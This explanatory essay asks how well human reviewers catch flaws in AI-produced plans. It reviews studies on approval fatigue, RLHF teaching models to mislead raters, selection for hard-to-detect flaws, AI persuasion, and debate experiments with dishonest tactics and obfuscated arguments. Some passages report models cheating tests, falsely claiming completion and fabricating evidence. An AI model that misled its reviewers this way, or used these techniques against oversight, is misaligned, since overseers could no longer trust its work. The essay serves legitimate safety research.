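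Some of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The Wason selection task is closer to reviewing. Students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and chose which to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Only the 8 and the brown card can reveal a violation, but people often turn over the green one. In another version, students chose which customers' ages or drinks to check in a bar. In the base-rate questions, students judged, for example, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, given how rare the disease is and how often the test is wrong.

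| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Wason task, cards | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
| Wason task, bar | 28% | 59% | +3 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | +8 points |

Only the 10-point improvement was statistically significant. In another task, irrelevant numbers distorted students' estimates as much with the large bonus as with the small one. On average, the 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who forecast the results expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

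The students clearly tried harder, since they took 39% longer overall. But an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. Enke and colleagues conclude that these problems mostly require "the right way of looking at the problem". The exception fits this explanation because anyone who checks the tempting answer can see that it's wrong. A ball at 10 and a bat at 110 cost 120 together, not 110.

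The experiment doesn't rule out moderate benefits, since the 95% confidence intervals for two of the tasks include improvements of up to 18 points. A bonus is also different from the fear of causing a disaster, and the students could only think for another minute or so, while an organisation with a lot at stake could hire a specialist. Still, higher stakes didn't prevent radiologists from missing more cancers in ordinary work than in the lab, and the bonus in Recchia's first experiment made no detectable difference, though it didn't reward correct answers.

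### When more effort helps

Suppose a reviewer seriously checks an item with probability *e*, and a serious check exposes a flaw with probability *k*. The detection rate is then *e* × *k*. Higher stakes should mainly raise *e*, so they help most when reviewers could easily find the flaw but aren't looking.

The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment went beyond the compulsory check for about 92% of the silent defects (*e*) and recognised about 42%, so *k* was about 46%. Going beyond it for every defect would have raised the detection rate by only four points. Higher stakes would help more if they also led people to choose better checks. Participants who investigated a specific risk recognised the defect in 30 of 40 cases, and if everyone had done as well, the detection rate would have reached 75%. But choosing a check that could expose a defect is much like choosing which cards to turn over,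 and the large bonus didn't help students do that.

An experiment by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggests otherwise. By default, the agent used to ask users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

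If, to use an invented figure, 90% of people who read such a command properly would reject it, then only about 15% of the testers can have read it properly, and full attention would have raised the detection rate from 13.6% to 90%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving the command did no harm, so people with something to lose might well do much better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an AI classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

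A superhuman planner's mistakes would probably be harder to see than a command to delete the wrong files. As the capability gap grows, *k* should fall, and making reviewers more attentive should help less. The stakes would still matter for obvious flaws, which could include some of the worst ones.

### Having to answer for a decision

Accountability means that someone may have to explain a decision to others. Researchers have studied whether it reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how strong this tendency can be. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also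 gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. Students even underestimated the aid's reliability, so doubting it wasn't enough to make them check.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Only a later analysis found that pilots who already felt accountable did better. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also linked their results to whether people felt accountable. These findings don't show that an organisation can make reviewers more careful by, for example, requiring them to sign a form, since conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

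The wider research on accountability is also mixed. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. People become more self-critical if they know before deciding that they'll have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and if they don't have to defend anything they've already said or done.

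People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards its view, and those who have already committed themselves put much of their effort into defending their position. According to a National Academies text on intelligence analysts, accountability may change what people say they think without changing how they think.

These conditions would be hard to meet when someone reviews a large plan for approval. The reviewer may know that her director wants the factory. In an arrangement like Drexler's, where a plan proceeds in small, monitored steps, someone who approved the first step would have a reason to defend it when problems appeared later. An organisation could reduce these problems by using different reviewers for later steps and not telling them what management prefers.

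An organisation also has to decide what to hold reviewers accountable for. If a plan takes ten years to succeed or fail, the organisation can't judge reviewers promptly on outcomes, so it might ask them to justify their reasoning instead. According to *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), this worked better than accountability for outcomes in simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece of information separately and add up the results. Asking for justification had no such advantage when the pieces interacted, as the parts of a plan usually do. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify their judgments made people less confident but didn't change their accuracy or strategy. Lower confidence might still be useful if it led reviewers to ask for help more often, but the experiments didn't test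 this.

### Approvals in real work

In Anthropic's records, people using Claude Code on their own work approved 97% of its permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 1% of the requests were dangerous, users could reject all of those and 2% of the safe ones, and still approve 97%. But many users had chosen not to review at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

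Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't automatically carry the habit of clicking "approve" over to larger decisions. However, a user may reject a plan simply because she wanted something else. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the approved or rejected plans were flawed, so the figure can't be converted into a detection rate.

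Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. Having their own work at stake evidently didn't protect all the users. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work. Flagging more minor problems in one mode would also lower that mode's percentage.

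As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. As Anthropic pointed out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may have come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. They may also be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. That makes sense if they can stop the agent before it does damage, but it wouldn't work for a plan whose first step is irreversible.

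### Twice as many changes, and fewer readers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests written per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level.

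| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Given the shares in the table, the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people reviewed more in total but covered a smaller share of the work.

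The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that it rules out hidden downsides. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem after the merge and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Problems may go unnoticed more often when fewer people read the code.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed. Reviewers miss 50, and colleagues later revert 20 of those, leaving 30 in the product. If reviewers become less careful and miss 80, and colleagues again revert 20, the revert rate is still 2%, but the flaws left in the product have doubled to 60. A flat rate could also mean that AI reviewers replaced human ones successfully, that the AI wrote better code, or that human review had never caught many serious errors. Without an independent count of the flaws, the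 company can't tell which explanation is right.

People sometimes give AI-written code at least as much attention as human-written code. At this company, after the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments on the work of four out of five coding agents than on human work. But in the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Attention seems to vary at least as much with the project and the workload as with whether an AI wrote the code.

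### When rejecting a plan costs the reviewer more

Real stakes can also make people more willing to approve. By the rule given earlier, a reviewer should require more evidence before reporting a flaw when false alarms are harmful, and less when misses are harmful. But she may respond to the consequences each mistake would have for her, which can differ greatly from the consequences for everyone else.

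Suppose 10% of plans are flawed and a miss harms the organisation 100 times as much as a false alarm. The reviewer should approve a plan only if the evidence she has seen is at least 11 times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one. Now suppose five people sign each approval and share the blame equally, only half of all failures are traced back to the review, and she alone takes the blame for a delay. A miss is then only 10 times as bad for her as a false alarm, so she can approve a plan when the evidence is just 1.1 times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one. Making the possible disaster larger would make her more careful, but less than it should, because she would bear only a tenth of the added harm.

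Deadlines and competition give reviewers more reason not to reject a plan, because everyone can see the delay or the lost contract, while nobody may ever learn that the rejected plan would have failed. If the organisation has already bought the land, rejecting the plan also means admitting that the money was wasted. The software company's goal was based on the number of merged changes, so careful review could only slow progress towards it. Developers don't seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but nobody had set a similar goal for the quality of review.

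The people a reviewer answers to may also prefer a convenient conclusion. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Reviewers don't always give in to pressure. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code even though the agent pressed for its acceptance.

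An organisation could try to make reviewers face consequences for careless approval. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If they can't, development that depends on the work would stop until they can. Such audits may be most needed where the stakes are already high. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

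Such audits would meet some of Tetlock's conditions. People would know before accepting the work that they might have to explain it, and independent auditors might not share management's hopes for it. But the people being audited would still be defending a decision they had already made, and nobody has yet tested whether the audits would reduce misses. Bodkin and colleagues require a thorough understanding of a project's design and behaviour, but only a limited understanding of why AI models behave as they do. An organisation using a superhuman planner would have to decide which parts of a plan its reviewers must understand thoroughly. If it required this for every part, it might have to reject the plans that made the planner worth using, but with too low a standard, reviewers could pass the audit without being able to find the flaws.

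## Are errors harder to catch when a system has been trained to win approval?

Training may change which errors reach reviewers. Developers often train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their work. When raters overlook a flaw and approve the work, the training rewards the flaw too, while the errors they notice become rarer. A system trained this way might make fewer mistakes than before, but even careful reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

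A natural error is a mistake that nobody intended, such as a cost the planner added up wrongly. An approval-optimised error is also unintended, but it has survived because training or selection favoured work that reviewers accepted. In deliberate deception, the system misleads reviewers to achieve some goal. The same wrong cost could get into a plan in any of these ways, but an error that has already got past many raters is likely to get past the next reviewer too.

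Natural and approval-optimised errors are hard to separate in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes learning from human feedback as the most popular way to refine a language model after its initial training. The "natural" errors in the experiments described earlier therefore probably include some that human ratings had helped to preserve, whereas most planted flaws have not gone through that kind of selection.

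### How selection lowers the detection rate

Suppose a planner makes two types of flaws, and reviewers catch 90% of type A and 20% of type B. At first, 90% of its flaws are type A, so reviewers catch 83% of all flaws (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). Developers then train the planner on the reviewers' verdicts, and each type of flaw persists in proportion to how often reviewers approve it, which is 10% of the time for type A and 80% for type B. Each round of training therefore multiplies the ratio of B to A by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9 and then to 64:9.

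| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws that are type B | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| Detection rate | 83% | 57% | 29% |
| Missed flaws, if the total stays at 100 | 17 | 43 | 71 |
| Missed flaws, if caught flaws simply disappear | 17 | 7 | 5 |

The reviewers are as good at the end of training as they were at the start, but they catch a smaller share of the flaws. How much harm this does depends on what replaces the flaws that training removes. If the planner learns to do those parts correctly, reviewers miss fewer flaws in total. If it can't and makes less visible mistakes instead, four times as many flaws get through.

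More generally, let *m* be the chance that reviewers miss a particular flaw. After one round of this selection, the average miss rate becomes

average *m* + Var(*m*) / average *m*.

If all flaws are equally hard to catch, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing. But the variance in real studies can be large. Of the billing and class-times mistakes in Dissanayake's experiment, programmers repaired 75% of one kind and 8% of the other. If a system made both kinds equally often, these programmers would repair 42% of its mistakes at first and 23% after one round of selection.

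Selection for flaws that reviewers miss can also happen without any training, for example when a company keeps buying from whichever AI supplier gets the most plans past its reviewers.

### An experiment with weak rewards

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training misleads real reviewers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

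In the reading task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one that imitated chatbot users' general preferences. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python solutions to difficult problems. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, but in a pilot they had noticed that reviewers wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, out of an average of 34.

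Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Increase |
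|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The miss-rate increases that the paper's summary gives as "24.1%" and "18.3%" are in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rates rose by between 50% and 62%, while the models barely improved at the tasks themselves.

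Wen and colleagues calculated miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, at least among the programmers, who spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

On the reading task, the trained model's output contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

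The researchers also tried a method that looks for signs of deliberate deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's trained model. A lab that tests its safeguards only against deliberate deception could therefore overestimate how well they would work against errors that result from training for approval.

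### What the training left out

The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. They received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. In roughly 86–88% of cases, this wasn't enough to settle the answer. The model could therefore usually be right only by luck, and the obvious way to raise its score was to argue more convincingly.

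Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading setups. With the original limits, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, it learned little, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original pattern therefore seems to depend partly on the model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

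Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check long documents either. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts. That is a reasonable defence of studying weak raters, but Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these limits and presented the training as standard practice.

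The critics didn't repeat the human review, so it's unclear how often people would miss the errors that their corrected model still made. Accuracy of 72% leaves 28 wrong answers in 100, compared with 51 before training. If the miss rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, reviewers would have approved about 20 of those wrong answers, compared with 24 before training, even though errors had become much harder to catch.

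The programming result has held up better, though Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions were too long to fit in the model's input, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. However, the best evidence in Wen's study for the size of the effect on reviewers comes from ten students checking the work of one small model.

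A superhuman planner could find a good plan, just as the model in the corrected experiment could find the answer in the passage. But its raters might be unable to tell whether the plan was good, like the reward models in the original experiment, which had never seen the passage. Chandna and colleagues always limited the model and the reward models together, so their results don't show what happens when only the rater lacks the information.

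### Why the problem might get worse

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors to become harder to catch as AI systems take over more difficult work. They imagine AI agents doing alignment research, working out how to make their own successors pursue the goals people intend, and people using the results to estimate whether the next system is safe. The researchers think this estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents aren't deceiving anyone on purpose, because the research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge poorly. Deciding whether a ten-year plan to develop a drug is sound seems to be a similar task.

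Bowkis and colleagues base part of their argument on a selection mechanism they call optimisation pressure. Because developers train the agents on human feedback, the errors that remain will be the ones people don't spot. They support this step with reasoning rather than an experiment, so it depends on evidence such as Wen's. They also cite figures on how often current systems misbehave on hard tasks. Given impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures don't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

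Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't make. An agent might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test another AI system for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to that system. A reviewer could fix this in seconds if she thought to look. The example is plausible, but they give no measurements of how reviewers cope with unfamiliar mistakes.

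Errors in AI work may also be more alike than errors in human work, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten independent studies each double the odds that a system is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption, however, they may provide little more evidence than one. The parts of a factory plan could likewise share a mistaken demand forecast, and their agreement would falsely reassure a reviewer. The overlap among AI code reviewers described earlier suggests that AI systems share blind spots, but not that they share more of them than human experts, who also learn from the same textbooks.

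The most speculative step concerns arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because they use concepts no human has. Nobody can test this step properly until such arguments exist. A proof checker could verify some of them, but probably few of those a plan depends on.

In many fields, later results expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues think this safeguard would fail in alignment research, because people might not discover that a system was unsafe until they had deployed it. A plan carried out in small, reversible steps would give reviewers more chances to correct their mistakes, so the argument is strongest for plans that can't be stopped once they begin.

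### Rewarding work that people can check

Developers could respond by rewarding work for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. The researchers randomly assigned the prover to be "helpful", which earned rewards for convincing correct solutions, or "sneaky", which earned rewards for convincing wrong ones. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and repeated the process.

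In the formal version of this game, the reward *r* depends on *v*, the verifier's confidence in the solution, and *q*, which is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. It must satisfy

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all *v*₁ and *v*₂, and

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

A helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Convincingness affects a solution's ranking only against others that are equally correct. But when developers train a system on human ratings alone, a convincing mistake can get as high a reward as a correct answer.

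Kirchner and colleagues then had people check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Only the small verifier model had checked solutions during training, so both effects carried over from a model to people. The results for the sneaky solutions support the selection mechanism in a setting where the researchers knew every answer, but the researchers had deliberately rewarded errors.

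The results for the helpful solutions are encouraging, but they measure people's overall accuracy rather than the share of errors they caught. More of the helpful solutions were correct in later rounds, so people who tended to accept whatever they read might also have scored better.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The researchers call the lower accuracy of the checkable solutions a "legibility tax". An organisation might gladly accept somewhat worse plans if it could check them, but it would find this harder if a competitor didn't do the same.

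A bigger obstacle is that the method depends on knowing the right answers during training. Developers could train a planner on problems whose outcomes they know and hope that its other plans would be just as easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether such training carries over to harder work unless they can judge that work.

### Keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training

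An organisation could instead prevent its reviewers' verdicts from influencing the planner's training. In the selection example, training that removed both types of flaw at the same rate would leave the mix at 90/10 and the detection rate at 83%.

Wen and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained their models on true correctness instead of the weaker rewards. The models became more accurate, and miss rates rose much less than before. Reviewers of the programs also became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, reviewers generally found the model's arguments unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the apparent detection was confusion. Counting those answers as rejections would still protect an organisation willing to reject whatever its reviewers can't follow.

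Using different people for rating and reviewing doesn't stop errors from becoming harder to catch. In Wen's reading task, the ratings behind the rewards came from people other than the final reviewers, and the programming model was trained without the reviewers' tests. The checker in Kirchner's experiment wasn't human. In each case, reviewers still had more trouble with the errors after training, presumably because they missed much the same things as the person or program that supplied the reward. A training signal with different blind spots, such as measured outcomes or a proof checker, should give better protection.

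Mixing the signals may also help less than expected. Suppose auditors check a random half of the plans during training and catch every flaw, while ordinary reviewers judge the rest. Type A flaws then survive 5% of the time and type B flaws 40% of the time, so type B flaws are still eight times as likely to survive. Training would remove flaws faster, but the reviewers' detection rate would fall just as it did before.

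Reviewers' verdicts can influence a planner even if nobody uses them for training. If the planner keeps revising a rejected plan until the reviewers accept it, this selects for approval within a single project. The reviewers need to explain their objections so that the planner can fix real flaws, but those explanations could also help it produce a version whose flaws they won't notice.

### When the planner can argue its case

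A planner that can talk to its reviewers might also win approval by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

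The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. Human debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

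Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't measure error detection. Their participants gave opinions on policies and weren't asked to look for mistakes. Changing someone's mind with good arguments isn't harmful, and a planner that could explain a sound plan persuasively would be useful. Persuasion makes it harder for a reviewer to tell sound plans from flawed ones only if it works better for the flawed ones.

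Persuasion could weaken review even without that difference, by making a reviewer more willing to accept any plan, flawed or sound. Take a reviewer who misses 60% of flaws and accepts 90% of sound plans. Suppose a persuasive case lowers her threshold for acceptance by half a standard deviation in the signal detection model, without changing her *d′*. She now misses 77% of flaws and accepts 96% of sound plans. Her approval is then weaker evidence that a plan is sound, because it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.80 instead of 0.67.

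Knowledge gave Hackenburg's participants only modest protection against the AI's persuasion, though expert reviewers might be harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

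An organisation could remove some of the AI's advantage in speed by letting reviewers read the plan at their own pace instead of discussing it live. The advantage in length would be harder to remove, because nobody can describe a factory in 50 words, and a strict limit would also cut details that reviewers need to check the plan.

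## Can skilled human deceivers stand in for a superhuman planner?

A superhuman planner that set out to deceive its reviewers could choose where to put the flaws in a plan and then argue that they weren't flaws. Researchers can imitate this by asking people who argue well to defend something false. If these people regularly fool less knowledgeable reviewers, a superhuman planner presumably could too, but if they fail, it's harder to know what to conclude.

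In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training AI systems whose work nobody can check directly to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson. That would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. If researchers could find rules that rewarded the physicist for honest answers, they might use similar rules to train such systems. If they found none, training the systems would probably be difficult too.

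### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

The team used short puzzles from the book "Thinking Physics". One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. A judge who found the physics confusing then had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they thought honesty needed more than a slight statistical edge.

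The researchers first planned to show free-text debates to online workers, but they worried that the workers would rush. They switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the expert debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so more time and effort evidently weren't enough when one of the experts was trying to mislead the judge.

The researchers then changed the rules each time they found a dishonest tactic that worked. Barnes and Christiano continued this work in 2020 in *Debate update*. Together, the two projects dealt with at least six tactics.

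| What the dishonest debater did | How the researchers changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions or pretended not to understand them | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the winner of the last round wins the debate |
| Set up the problem in a misleading way and left the other side to attack it | Both debaters write at the same time, and both must make a case of their own |
| Used a phrase with two meanings and switched between them | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |
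| Made true claims that together suggested something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returned to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing what to discuss next costs points |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was right | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are |

It was especially hard to expose a dishonest debater who switched between two meanings of a term. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The displacement increases only if the term means the ice alone, but water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together also increases. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could defend it by using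 the meaning that made it true. Honest debaters often failed to explain this to a judge in 250 characters.

Human deceivers may be harder to pin down than an AI system in one way, because researchers can copy an AI system but not a person. Reviewers of a planner could question several copies separately. Questioning an earlier copy helps because it doesn't know which step the opponent will attack later, so it has to commit to an answer. The researchers' human debaters had to replay part of the debate instead, or bring in a teammate who had seen only the beginning.

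In 2020, the researchers also screened their online judges, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges were careful but knew little physics. As with other experiments on novices, the results may not carry over to expert reviewers.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

None of the new rules dealt with what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These contain a fatal error, and both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is.

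Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. The honest debater can prove this with a test that shows a number has smaller factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Someone who could always tell could find a factor by searching ever narrower ranges, but factoring numbers this large is far too hard for anyone to do in a debate.

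A debater can repeat the trick. To defend a false statement *F*, she picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. She can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false. A reviewer who checks 20 of them at random without error has only a 2% chance of finding the false one.

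A reviewer can't reject every argument this long, because sound arguments can look much the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics, they reached around 30 claims before they had covered half of the steps. If a reviewer is 99% sure of each of 30 claims, and her doubts are independent, she should be only 74% sure that all of them are true. Either debater, honest or dishonest, can therefore accuse the other of hiding a flaw somewhere.

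Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a good debate, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the test. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Perhaps a physicist new to the arguments would have found some of them quickly.

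One case arose without elaborate construction, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was sure it would, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the mistake in an argument for the opposite answer, which relied on the principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The honest debater therefore failed to find the flaw even though the dishonest one had exactly the same ability.

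A plan for a factory might similarly rest on a thousand assumptions about suppliers, prices and construction times. An AI critic could have good reason to expect the factory to fail but not know which assumption is wrong. The best protection is a plan that doesn't need every assumption to hold. If a plan fails only when at least a tenth of its assumptions are false, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding a false one, compared with 2% for a plan that a single false assumption can ruin.

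Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) described ways around obfuscated arguments as an active area of research. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a partial solution that also favours robust arguments, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability, not find the flaw. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't do this reliably, and the argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match the prover in this game without needing much more computing power.

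Some sound arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities of its claims wouldn't overturn its conclusion. The method therefore lowers the miss rate but raises more false alarms, and many good plans may be too sensitive to such changes to pass. The result is mathematical and assumes that people can judge the small remaining questions correctly. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

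### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

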